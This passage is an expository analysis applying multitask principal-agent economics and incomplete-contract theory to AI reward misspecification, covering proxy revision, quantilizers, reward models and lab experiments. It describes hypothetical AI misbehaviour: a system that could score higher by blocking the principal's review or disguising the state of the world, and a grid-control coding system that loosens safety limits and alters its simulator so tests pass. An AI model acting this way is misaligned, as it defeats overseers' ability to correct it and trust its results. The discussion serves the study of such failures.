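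Imposing the restriction is the harder problem, because a principal who could list every omitted attribute and tell the system to leave each one alone would already have most of a complete objective. Researchers have therefore proposed penalizing impact in general, for example by measuring how far the world departs from what it would have been without the system. This covers attributes that nobody thought to list, but it also penalizes changes the principal would welcome, such as the move from (−1, 0.67) to (0, 0). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect impact limits to remain difficult to implement robustly.

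### Dividing the tasks between agents

If paying for basic skills draws a teacher away from writing, the board can give the two subjects to different teachers. Suppose two teachers each have the cost function ½(t − 2)², where t is total time, and the value to the pupils is twice the square root of the product of basic skills and writing. The board can measure basic skills perfectly but cannot measure writing.

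If both teachers teach both subjects, any reward for basic skills ends the teaching of writing, so the board pays fixed wages. Together the teachers supply 2 units of each subject, and the surplus is 4. If instead one teacher teaches only writing for a fixed wage, the board can pay the other 0.84 per unit of basic skills. That teacher works 2.84 units, writing stays at 2, and the surplus rises to 4.41. The board cannot reach the first-best surplus of 5 because it still cannot get more than 2 units of writing.

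Holmstrom and Milgrom study a more general case, with two identical agents and many small tasks that differ in how noisy their measures are. They prove that the agents should never share a task. An agent works on a task only if the incentive rate covers the cost of the time, so sharing would expose both agents to the same noise, and the principal would have to compensate both for the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that one agent should get all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure. The agent with the hard-to-measure tasks should work less and have weaker incentives, because a lighter workload makes each hour less costly and a lower rate is then enough to obtain it.

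Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can regroup tasks. For example, a factory worker's speed and care both affect the same goods, so the principal cannot assign speed to one worker and quality to another. If tasks are large, the need to share the work evenly may reverse some of the conclusions. The model also assumes that tasks are substitutes. If they are complements, splitting them between workers loses the benefit that doing one task has for the other.

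Splitting tasks between agents also removes only the competition for each agent's own time. If the pupils' hours are scarce, a teacher paid for basic skills still has a reason to fill the pupils' evenings with spelling homework, even if someone else teaches writing. The attributes in the AI model likewise compete for a resource in the world, so giving s₂ to a separate AI system would not stop the system that optimises s₁ from using up the resource s₂ needs.

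### Hiding the weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when this kind of secrecy is worthwhile. One of their examples is the law-school ranking that *U.S. News* compiles from published weights. Some deans have cut full-time enrollment to raise the median entrance score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

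Their model has two tasks, which the principal measures with some noise, and two equally common types of agent. Suppose half the teachers find writing 25% more costly than basic skills, and the other half find the reverse. The cost to a teacher of the first type is ½(e₁ + 1.25e₂)², where e₁ is effort on basic skills and e₂ is effort on writing. Teachers know their own type, but the board does not. The board wants balance, so it gives the smaller effort a weight of three-quarters and the larger a weight of one-quarter.

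If the board announces equal rates, each teacher does only the task they find easier. To get a teacher to do both, the board has to pay 25% more for the task that teacher finds harder. But teachers who find that task easier would choose the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly announced linear contracts gets both types of teacher to do both tasks. At best, the board gets balanced work from one type and pays the other type extra to choose the contract intended for it.

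Now suppose the board announces that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which of the two subjects determines the bonus. A teacher who has taught only basic skills gets a full bonus or none. A teacher who dislikes risk can reduce this gamble by teaching some of each subject. If r is the dislike of risk and b is the rate on the chosen subject, the gap between the two efforts is

ln(1.25) / (rb)

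so more cautious teachers and higher rates both give more balanced work. In the general version, the board also pays a fraction k of the main rate on the other subject, and a smaller k pushes teachers harder towards balance.

Whether this beats an open scheme depends on r. The calculations below use Ederer and colleagues' formulas and give the board's payoff as a share of what it would earn if it knew each teacher's type.

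| Scheme | Cautious teachers, accurate measures (r = 4, σ² = 0.02) | Less cautious teachers, noisier measures (r = 1, σ² = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Best open menu | 51% | 51% |
| Best coin-toss scheme | 66% | 35% |

The product rσ² is the same in both columns, so the open menu performs equally well in both. The coin toss does worse when r is 1 because less cautious teachers hedge less. To make them hedge, the board has to set the two possible pay schemes further apart, which exposes the teachers to more noise.

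An opaque contract outperforms an open one when agents are risk-averse, when they only slightly prefer one task to another, when the principal strongly values balance between tasks, or when the noise in the measures is small or common to all of them. An open contract is always better if the principal knows which task each agent prefers, if agents are not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task.

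Ederer and colleagues consider only pay rules that are linear once the coin has landed. They acknowledge that an arbitrarily complicated open contract could serve the principal better than the coin toss, though it would be hard to describe and understand. The outcome is the same if the principal cannot commit to a fair coin and instead chooses the odds while the agent is working.

The main limitation of secret weights as a remedy for incomplete measures is that the board must be able to measure writing. A board with two measures can get balanced work by keeping the weights secret, but secrecy does nothing for a subject that no exam could cover. Secrecy can also save money, because a principal with many measurable tasks can check a random few.

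An AI system that maximises its average score is risk-neutral, so it has no reason to hedge. If the system in the exponential example knows only that a coin will decide between s₁ and s₂, it maximises ½s₁ + ½s₂ and ends at (0, 0), the best state. It does so because this averaged proxy includes both attributes. Any attribute that appears in none of the possible proxies still falls to its floor, for the reason Theorem 1 gives.

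### Revising the proxy before it does harm

A principal can also use an incomplete proxy and replace it from time to time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that, at regular intervals, the principal sees the current state and the path to it, then keeps the proxy, sends a new one, or switches the system off.

Without further assumptions, this does not help. Their Proposition 3 concerns the worst case, in which the system raises an included attribute by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one, for example by adding 0.01 to s₁ and taking 100 from s₂. This counts as progress on the proxy and can happen before the earliest review. A principal who wants the best guaranteed outcome therefore does best to switch the system off at once, which yields no gain and no loss.

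Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it changes nothing more than it has to. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. An efficient recommender may still reduce diversity, but only when doing so allows more revenue or engagement.

By Theorem 3, the principal should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those that add the most true value per unit of resource. The proxy should be the true value function with the omitted attributes fixed at their current levels. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient gain on this proxy also raises true value, because an efficient system takes resources from omitted attributes only to spend them on included ones, which add more value per unit. Close to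 the current state, sensitivities change too little to reverse this difference.

The table follows an efficient system in the exponential example from (−1, 0.67) as it optimises s₁.

| s₁ (the proxy) | s₂ (omitted) | Sensitivity of s₁ | Sensitivity of s₂ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
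| 0.67 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| 1 | −1.87 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

At first, each unit of resource moved from s₂ to s₁ adds 0.73 and removes 0.34, so s₁ is the right proxy. The net gain per unit shrinks as s₁ rises and reaches zero at (0, 0), where the sensitivities are equal. Every further unit does harm, and by (0.67, −1) the total gain is gone. The proxy is the same throughout, so there is a benefit only if the transfer stops before that point.

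Proposition 4 turns this into a rule about how often to review the system. If the system can change the world only at a limited speed, the furthest it can move the world between reviews is that speed multiplied by the interval. Improvement is certain as long as this distance stays inside the neighbourhood of Theorem 3. If s₁ can rise by 0.1 between reviews, the principal can track the system through the states in the table and switch it off at (0, 0). If s₁ can rise by 2, the world is at (1, −1.87) by the next review, which is worse than at the start.

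The neighbourhood also shrinks as the sensitivities converge. At s₁ = −0.05, a step of 0.1 would take the system to 0.05, where true value is no higher than before. To keep the guarantee until the system reaches the best state, the principal must review more often, or slow the system down, as it gets closer. But the overshoot there is tiny, so a principal who accepts a small loss can keep a fixed review schedule.

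In the model, the effects of a late review are also reversible. At (1, −1.87) the principal can name s₂ as the new proxy, and the system will move back towards (0, 0). Such reversibility is realistic for a website's video rankings, less so for the community that used the site, and not at all for a fish stock that has died out.

With more than two attributes, the method can stop short of the best state. In the recommender example, with the same starting ranking and a proxy that can hold two attributes, the principal names revenue and engagement quality. If the system takes all the resources it needs from diversity, those three attributes meet at about 4.12 while well-being stays at 7. True value is then 19.4, compared with 20 in the best state, but the theorem no longer identifies a safe pair because the three most sensitive attributes are now equal. If a proxy could hold only one attribute,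 the guarantee would fail at the start, because revenue and engagement quality tie for the highest sensitivity.

Proposition 5 closes this gap by combining revision with fixed omitted attributes. At each review, the principal names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system moves resources between them while all other attributes stay fixed. From the same start, the principal might name revenue and diversity, which brings both to 5 and true value to 18. At the next review, engagement quality is the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and naming them brings both to 5 and true value to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure always converges to a best state if true value is concave and the constraint is convex. They add that it needs the assumptions behind both methods, each of which is hard to meet in practice.

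### What the principal has to know

To apply Theorem 3, the principal must know the level of every attribute, its marginal value and its marginal resource use. A principal who knew all this at every state could write down true value and would not need a proxy. The theorem therefore helps only a principal who can observe everything that matters but cannot put it into the objective.

That combination is possible. A website could survey its users about well-being once a year, which is too slow and expensive for a system to optimise against every day but good enough for revising the proxy. Ranking a few attributes at the current state is also easier than valuing every possible state. But Proposition 5 requires more than ranking. In the recommender example, the later proxy has to include well-being, which was extremely hard to measure. Regular reviews also don't help with an attribute that nobody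 has noticed, because the principal will never name it.

Errors in the ranking do immediate harm. If the principal at (−1, 0.67) wrongly believes s₂ is the more sensitive attribute and names it, the system raises s₂ to 1 by lowering s₁ to −1.87, and true value falls from −0.33 to −0.87.

Frequent reviews do not help if each one misses the same thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a program that repeatedly replaces itself with a version that scores higher on a set of tasks. The measured score counts only the tasks the program solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it would eventually solve. The paper proves that there are programs whose measured score rises in every round, from 0 to k over k rounds, while their true score falls from 2k to k. This can happen if each update makes the program solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another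 that it used to solve slowly. The paper recommends keeping the time limit short for everyday checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. The longer evaluation can reveal only the loss of tasks that the program used to solve within the longer limit.

A person can also correct individual actions instead of revising the objective. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) tests a training method that combines an imperfect proxy with a labeller's examples of what the system should have done. On a simulated highway-driving task, the method quickly and stably matched the labeller's performance for proxies with different degrees of error. A standard algorithm trained on the proxy alone was unstable and often settled on worse behaviour. In most of the Atari games tested, using both the proxy and corrections gave better results than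 corrections alone. The labeller was a program written for each task, so the experiments show what correction achieves when the corrector already behaves well in every situation it meets.

### Whether the agent will accept revision

The model also assumes that the system accepts each new proxy and optimises it without trying to influence the next one. Yet if the floor of s₂ is −10, a system that optimises s₁ raises it from 0 to 2.27 if the principal leaves it running at (0, 0), whereas s₁ stays at 0 if the principal switches it off. A system that can plan for the review could therefore score higher by preventing it, or by making the world look as if s₁ were still the most sensitive attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their solution depends on ensuring that the system does not hinder the principal's ability to adjust the proxy, but their model does not show how to ensure this.

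Workers and firms can also anticipate revisions. Officials running one public job-training programme kept revising its performance measures, so the people rewarded on those measures had good reason to consider the next version as well as the current one.

### Optimising less

A principal that cannot revise the proxy in time might limit how hard the system optimises it. Cross and colleagues conclude from their results that designers should do this rather than rely only on training before deployment. Their example is the *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions instead of always taking the best one. Limiting optimisation in this way is the closest counterpart in AI to lowering a worker's incentive strength.

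A quantilizer works well against rare errors. Suppose the railway system with the overvalued crash can choose among 1,000 equally likely settings of its switches. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth, or 100 settings, crashes the trains 1% of the time, whereas a full maximiser would crash them every time. But the quantilizer also misses the best safe setting 99% of the time.

Omitting an attribute causes a different kind of error, because it makes the proxy wrong in the same direction almost everywhere. In the exponential example, suppose the available states use up the whole resource and have s₂ spread evenly between −10 and 1. The tenth of states with the highest s₁ have s₂ between −10 and −8.9 and a true value between −7.7 and −6.7. Choosing at random among them is hardly better than maximising s₁, which gives −7.7. The quantilizer protects the principal only if the actions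 it chooses from rarely make s₂ very low, for example because they resemble what careful people already do.

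## Treating the evaluation of a language model as an incomplete contract

People work under incomplete contracts all the time, usually without disaster. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) ask why, and whether an AI system could have the same protection. They treat a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, as a contract that cannot cover every case.

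A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Even simple contracts are incomplete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

### Which lessons carry over

Rewards have gaps for many of the same reasons contracts do. Nobody can foresee every case, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes a lot of work. Just as a contract cannot depend on something a court cannot verify, a reward cannot depend on something nobody knows how to teach a system to recognise. People writing either one may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, much as economists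 look for the best incomplete contract.

They take one piece of advice directly from Holmström and Milgrom. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Designers may therefore need to reward speed less than they could, and sometimes it may be better not to reward an easily measured outcome at all. The school board had the same reason to pay little for test scores, but its teacher did some writing without being paid for it. A car whose only objective is speed won't make room for other drivers, even if the reward for speed is halved. The advice works only if the car has some other objective, such as a weak and unreliable reward for cooperative driving.

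Giving an agent ownership also has a counterpart in AI design. A designer could also reward a social network's photo-tagging system for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalise it for bad publicity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention Google's software that labelled black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all such measures. In Baker's terms, these broader rewards replace a precise but distorted measure with a noisier one that is closer to true value. The noise matters less than it would with a human agent, because a system that maximises its average score needs no compensation for risk. But the new measure still omits harms that don't affect the company.

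### The vase

Suppose a mover earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. She walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, whereas a robot with the same reward knocks it over.

The mover's contract has unwritten terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose the job, and she will probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs fill the gaps in the contract, and both sides know this when they agree to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need similar support from outside the reward.

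They propose that the system learn to predict whether people would judge an action wrongful in its context, and count a predicted wrong against the action. They think writing a community's norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

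If a robot could predict what people would condemn, its prediction would replace a part of the human arrangement that doesn't carry over, since a robot has no wages to lose and no reputation to protect. The prediction would still be a learned measure with gaps, because people condemn only what they notice. An answer from a language model (a system trained to produce text) may contain an error too subtle for any reader to object to.

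Bargaining doesn't carry over easily either, because designers do not negotiate a reward with the system that will receive it. Human agents also bring their own interests to a contract, whereas a designer chooses the system's goal, so in principle their interests agree. But once a designer has set a wrong reward, the system does well by pursuing it against the designer's interests, and the two conflict as they do in the economic models.

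Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield tentatively suggest that powerful systems might reveal how well aligned they are, as job applicants reveal their ability by getting an education that weaker candidates would find too difficult to be worthwhile. A human correction replaces the action the system prefers, so a misaligned system loses more from it than an aligned one. Willingness to ask for guidance could therefore be a sign of alignment. Counting the requests would not be enough to judge alignment, though, since a system could ask only where it already agrees with people.

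### A fixed budget and a partial evaluation

Designers often train language models under a form of contract. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a March 2026 preprint, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang represent this as a multitask problem.

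An answer has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among the qualities. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces an amount gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. True value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its weight wᵢ. The system behaves as if it were maximising the same sum with different weights:

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an evaluated quality

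(1 − λ)wᵢ for any other quality

Here rᵢ is the reward for a unit of quality i, λ is the weight on the evaluation, between 0 and 1, and 1 − λ is the extent to which the system has adopted the principal's goal as its own. The term 1 − λ plays the same role as the teacher's willingness to teach writing without being paid for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system, which optimises only its proxy, corresponds to λ = 1.

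In Proposition 1, Wang and Huang show that the system puts less than first-best effort into every unevaluated quality, so true value falls below its first-best level. The proof uses the ratio of the system's weight on each quality to the true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unevaluated quality and higher for every evaluated one, because rewards are positive. A little more effort adds equal value on every quality, measured by the system's weights at its optimum and by the true weights at first best. If some unevaluated quality received at least its first-best effort, the other unevaluated qualities would too, and every evaluated quality would receive more than its first-best effort. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

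The proof assumes that every quality deserves some effort. If an unevaluated quality is worth so little that even the first-best allocation gives it no effort, the system may lose nothing by ignoring it. The preprint wrongly claims that a loss is certain even then, but the exception matters little in practice.

For example, suppose a language model's answers should be accurate, pleasant to read and candid about uncertainty, with a weight of 1 on each. Evaluators reward the first two at their true worth and cannot judge candour. If effort e on any quality produces √e, the system's effort on each quality is proportional to the square of the weight it places on that quality. With λ = 0.5, the system's weights are (1, 1, 0.5), so candour gets 11% of the effort instead of the 33% it would get under the true weights.

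Each quality is proportional to the system's weight on it, so true value as a share of first best is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the system's weights. This is Baker's measure again, without the square because the budget is fixed. The share is 96% in the example, 86% if λ is 0.9, and still 82% at λ = 1, where candour has zero weight. Because no quality can fall below zero, the model describes neglect of a quality but cannot produce a disastrous outcome.

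### What the distortion index can predict

Wang and Huang acknowledge that Proposition 1 is an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's result. They see their contribution as the corollaries, which are meant to predict before deployment where a particular system will go wrong. Their *distortion index* is the system's weight on a quality divided by the true weight, so it is 1 − λ for unevaluated qualities and λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for evaluated ones. According to one corollary, if qualities respond equally to effort, the system puts more than first-best effort into an evaluated quality exactly when that quality's index is above 1.

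This is false. With the same three qualities and λ = 0.5, a reward of 1.2 for accuracy and 10 for pleasantness gives the system weights of (1.1, 5.5, 0.5). The index for accuracy is 1.1, so the corollary predicts too much effort on accuracy. But the effort on accuracy falls from 33% of the budget to about 4%, because pleasantness takes 95%. A designer who relied on the index would wrongly conclude that the system puts too much effort into accuracy.

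The reverse error also occurs. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.1, the index for accuracy is 0.9, yet the system puts 59% of its effort into accuracy because it has even less incentive to work on the other two qualities.

Effort on one quality depends on the rewards for all the others. The correct cut-off for a quality's index is the value to the system of a little more budget, divided by the value of the same increase at first best. In the example with rewards of 1.2 and 10, this ratio is 3.25, and only pleasantness, with an index of 5.5, exceeds it.

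The preprint also claims that a quality with a higher index gets more effort, but this requires the true weights to be equal. Suppose an unevaluated quality has a true weight of 10, and an evaluated one has a true weight of 1 and a reward of 2. With λ = 0.5, their indices are 0.5 and 1.5, but the unevaluated quality still gets 92% of the effort. At least when output is √e, the index correctly ranks qualities by the proportional change in effort from first best. Here the unevaluated quality's share of effort falls from 99% to 92%, while the evaluated one's rises from 1% to 8%.

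Wang and Huang propose obtaining the reward weights by differentiating the reward model, and the true weights by asking experts or users. But a reward model takes text as its input, so its score can't be differentiated with respect to accuracy. Someone would have to write slightly more accurate versions of many answers, keep everything else the same, and see how the score changes. Wang and Huang allow for such tests when the reward model's workings are hidden, but the tests are probably necessary in every case.

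### Whether more tools mean more distortion

Wang and Huang's most alarming claim is that distortion must keep rising in systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, because the share of qualities that are evaluated shrinks. The shrinking share follows from the preprint's assumptions. They cite Proposition 1 for the rise in distortion, but that proposition compares one system with first best and does not establish how the loss changes with coverage.

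Their own model leads to a different conclusion. Suppose all qualities have a weight of 1, every pair of tools adds a quality, and evaluators run one test per tool and reward each tested quality at its true worth. Output is again √e. The last three columns show true value as a share of first best.

| Tools | Qualities | Share of qualities tested | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
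| 5 | 15 | 33% | 94% | 69% | 58% |
| 19 | 190 | 10% | 96% | 58% | 32% |
| 99 | 4,950 | 2% | 99% | 68% | 14% |
| 999 | 499,500 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 93% | 4% |

The claim holds when λ is 1, a case the preprint excludes. For any lower λ, the share eventually recovers. The system divides its effort among untested qualities in the right proportions because it underweights them all by the same factor. As the number of untested qualities grows, less of the effort budget goes to the tested ones and the proportional loss shrinks. In absolute terms, the loss levels off if there is one test per tool and shrinks if the number of tests stays fixed.

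This gives little reassurance about real systems. With λ at 0.9, the recovery begins only after about twenty tools, and it depends on the system giving some weight to every one of half a million qualities. Designers may also raise the stakes on the tests as they add tools. If the tests always draw half of the effort, true value falls towards 71% of first best and does not recover. The danger of adding tools therefore depends on coverage, on how strongly the tests draw effort, and on how much of the goal the system has adopted.

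The preprint suggests a good experiment, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure qualities that the evaluation does not cover. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that beyond some level of capability a system starts to degrade the evaluation itself.

### Tests and internalised goals

Another corollary describes wider evaluation and better-internalised goals as complements, so that each makes the other more valuable. Wang and Huang infer that developers should work on both together. But their formula implies that the two are substitutes. The loss from an extra unevaluated quality grows with λ, so wider evaluation is worth most when the system has internalised little.

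At λ = 0 the system's objective matches the principal's, so the loss is zero however much the evaluation covers. In the table, going from 33% coverage to full coverage gains 6 percentage points when λ is 0.5 and 31 points when it is 0.9. The formula does not always hold, because partial improvements in coverage can hurt. At λ = 0.9, testing 10% of the qualities gives a worse result than testing 2%. A developer may still have good reason to both improve coverage and reduce λ, for example as insurance against failing at one.

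Because the budget is fixed in this model, rewards can only redirect the system's effort, not increase it. In the three-quality example with λ = 0.5, reducing both rewards from 1 to 0.1 raises true value from 96% to 99.9% of first best, and removing them would raise it to 100%. Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage therefore applies here, and the model includes none of the reasons to depart from it.

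Advice to remove the rewards would be absurd, since a language model's goals come largely from training on evaluations. Removing the rewards would probably change λ or leave the system unable to do the job. The preprint treats λ as given, so it cannot show what evaluation contributes by shaping the system's goals.

### One score for everything

Wang and Huang argue that a developer who tries to avoid these problems by scoring the whole piece of work with a single reward model ends up in the worst case. A single score provides only one dimension of feedback, they say, so K is 1 while N may be in the thousands, and the system can improve in only one direction.

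A single score is enough if it rises by wᵢ for each unit of quality i. Its angle with true value is then zero, and a system that optimises it reaches first best. Changes that leave this score unchanged also leave true value unchanged, so they do not need to be controlled. With λ = 1, a score that gives the three qualities weights of 1.3, 1 and 0.7 still delivers 97% of first best, while two tests that perfectly measure every quality except candour deliver 82%.

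The argument confuses two meanings of K. In Proposition 1, K is the number of qualities that affect the reward, and the system adds their rewards into a single number before it acts. In the reply, K is the number of figures the evaluator reports. The system's effort depends on how the score responds to each quality, although a single score does give less information to someone who wants to know what went wrong.

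In practice, a reward model may not respond to every quality in roughly the right proportion. If the people who compared the answers could not tell candour from evasion, the score probably ignores candour, even if it is called holistic. The model may also respond correctly to the answers it learned from but wrongly to the unusual answers that a strong optimiser finds.

Even a perfectly aligned score may not be the best one to use, because developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting version. In an example from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the starting model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With those values as the reward and a moderate penalty, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%,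 and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 and the same penalty, the share rises to 69% and the average value is 1.69.

The better reward in this example strengthens the incentive, from a gap of 1 to a gap of 3, without changing its direction. With many possible responses, the best shape of the reward changes too. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must stay between zero and a maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every response whose value to the user is above some threshold, and zero to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that the scheme delivers. The theorem assumes the user's values are known. If the estimate of those values omits a quality, the improved reward omits it too, and gives a stronger incentive in the wrong direction.

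### Rewards for outcomes only

Marklund and colleagues, whose bound on the information in a safe proxy appeared earlier, study what they call *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the system achieved it. The main alternative is to train a system to imitate people's actions, but this cannot reward it for curing a disease in a way that no person has thought of.

In one of their examples, an electricity company uses a coding system to run its grid and rewards the system for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system loosens the limits, so the shutdowns stop, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The objective omits the margin of safety, and the grid may suffer a catastrophic blackout. The company can fix the objective once somebody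 notices the trick, but there are too many possible tricks to exclude them all in advance.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the information requirement is so large. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups. The system will be able to reach the outcomes in only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The system picks the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For this pick to be safe half the time, the proxy must contain about 2.3 bits of information about the group's outcomes. Any group could be the reachable one, so the designer must supply this much for all 1,000, or about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare such a proxy to a contingency plan, and it is in effect a contract with a separate clause for every situation.

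The theorem treats outcomes as unrelated in value, so this is a contract without implied terms. Knowing that the owner would mind a broken vase gives no hint about a broken mirror. In Wang and Huang's model, N weights fix the value of every outcome. A thousand weights at 10 bits each take 10,000 bits, however many outcomes there are. The difficulty in that model is measuring the qualities, whereas in Marklund and colleagues' theorem it is stating what one wants. Human values are presumably somewhere between these extremes.

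Grouping similar outcomes lets one clause cover a whole group, but the requirement then depends on how likely it is that a capable system can reach a given group. Marklund and colleagues think a given group is no easier to reach than a given outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Their pessimism about generalisation rests on that assumption. If a capable system could reach at least one outcome in every group, the lower bound in the example would fall from 2,300 bits to 2.3, and the theorem would no longer give a reason to think a safe proxy is unattainable.

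The results also apply only when the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its surroundings. A system that keeps learning what people want could need much less information at the start. This continued learning is analogous to renegotiating a contract.

### Several copies of one model

A designer can give different rewards to several copies of the same model and combine their outputs, instead of improving one reward. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) determines when this achieves results that no single reward could. In the paper's setup, a reward cannot depend directly on an output's qualities, only on a few coarser features that each respond to several qualities. The model divides a limited budget among the qualities to score as highly as it can.

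Suppose a unit of the first quality adds 1 to feature A, a unit of the second adds 1 to feature B, and a unit of the third adds 0.6 to both. The designer wants half a unit of each of the first two and none of the third. With a budget of one unit, that mixture scores 0.5 on each feature, while a full unit of the third quality scores 0.6 on each. Every reward that rises with the features is therefore higher for the third quality than for the mixture. But if one copy of the model is rewarded only for A and another only for B, the first copy produces the first quality, the second produces the second, and averaging their outputs gives the desired mixture. The two-teacher solution to the school board's problem is similar, since neither agent has to choose between the tasks.

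Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried this on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, by asking it for lists of papers. They wanted a balance of complexity theory and macroeconomics but let themselves name only the broader topics of computer science theory and economics in the prompts. Combining the lists from two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest result from any single prompt they allowed was 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. When they could name the two narrow topics, one prompt was enough. The task is small, and they used the same model to classify the titles by topic, but the pattern held in almost all of their variations, including those with newer models.

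Combining outputs can also remove unwanted qualities. Suppose a model can produce a good quality only together with one of two bad ones. If one copy's output has the first bad quality and another's has the second, keeping only what the outputs have in common leaves only the good quality. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that this kind of filtering adds nothing if the model has no such limits on what it can produce, so filtering should become less useful as models improve. Adding outputs together can remain useful because it makes up for the coarseness of the reward.

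Neither adding the copies' outputs together nor keeping only what they share recovers a quality that affects none of the features. A copy that used any of its budget on such a quality could score higher by using it elsewhere, so every copy leaves the quality at zero unless it comes as a by-product of something else.

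## Field and laboratory experiments with workers and teachers

In the multitask model, pay for one task cuts effort on another only if the two compete (C₁₂ is positive) and the agent was already doing some of the other task unpaid. The theory doesn't establish whether either condition holds in a particular job, so economists have studied this by rewarding one part of a job and measuring another part that carries no reward. Measuring the unrewarded part is difficult because if researchers can see it, the employer usually can too, and workers who expect the employer to look have a reason to do it well whatever the bonus.

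### A two-task game in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter can make tasks compete for the worker's effort. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, had students in Munich play employers and workers. The worker chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit was 10e₁e₂ tokens. The same total effort therefore earned more when it was balanced. Efforts of 6 and 6 brought in 360 tokens, while efforts of 9 and 3 brought in 270. The worker's cost depended only on total effort, so the tasks were perfect substitutes, as in the remodelling example. In the first-best outcome, the worker puts 10 into each task, and the two sides have 850 tokens to share.

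Both players saw both efforts, but a contract could depend only on e₁. The employer could offer a fixed wage plus either a piece rate on the first task or a promised bonus that the employer was free not to pay. Each pair met once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation. If everyone were selfish, the best piece-rate contract would produce efforts of 9 and 1 and leave the employer 40 tokens. The bonus contract would produce nothing of value, because the worker would expect the employer not to pay the bonus.

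Workers responded to piece rates roughly as the model predicts. They put an average of 8.95 into the first task and 2.75 into the second, and by the last two of the ten rounds effort on the second task had dropped to the minimum of 1. Under bonus contracts, total effort was about the same (12.05, against 11.70 under piece rates), but workers split it almost evenly between the tasks. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens from a bonus contract and 67 from a piece rate, and workers also earned more with the bonus. Employers seem to have understood this from the start, since 267 of their 330 offers were bonus contracts.

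A worker who gave the maximum effort, at a cost of 150 tokens, received an average bonus of more than 250 tokens. Employers paid about 25 tokens less for each unit of difference between the worker's efforts on the two tasks. Still, in 45 of the 175 cases where total effort was 10 or more, the employer paid no bonus. In a quarter of the bonus contracts, the worker supplied the minimum effort on both tasks. Fehr and Schmidt explain this pattern by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs enough to give up money to reduce them, while others care only about their own earnings.

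The experimenters set C₁₂ themselves, so the game can't show whether real tasks compete, but it does show that people neglect the unpaid task when tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage depends on workers enjoying work, which the game left out by making every unit of effort above the minimum costly. No employer offered a piece rate of zero, and a generous fixed wage did very badly in a companion experiment with a single task. In the contract that succeeded, the principal looks over all the work and then decides what to pay, an arrangement that the 1991 model doesn't include.

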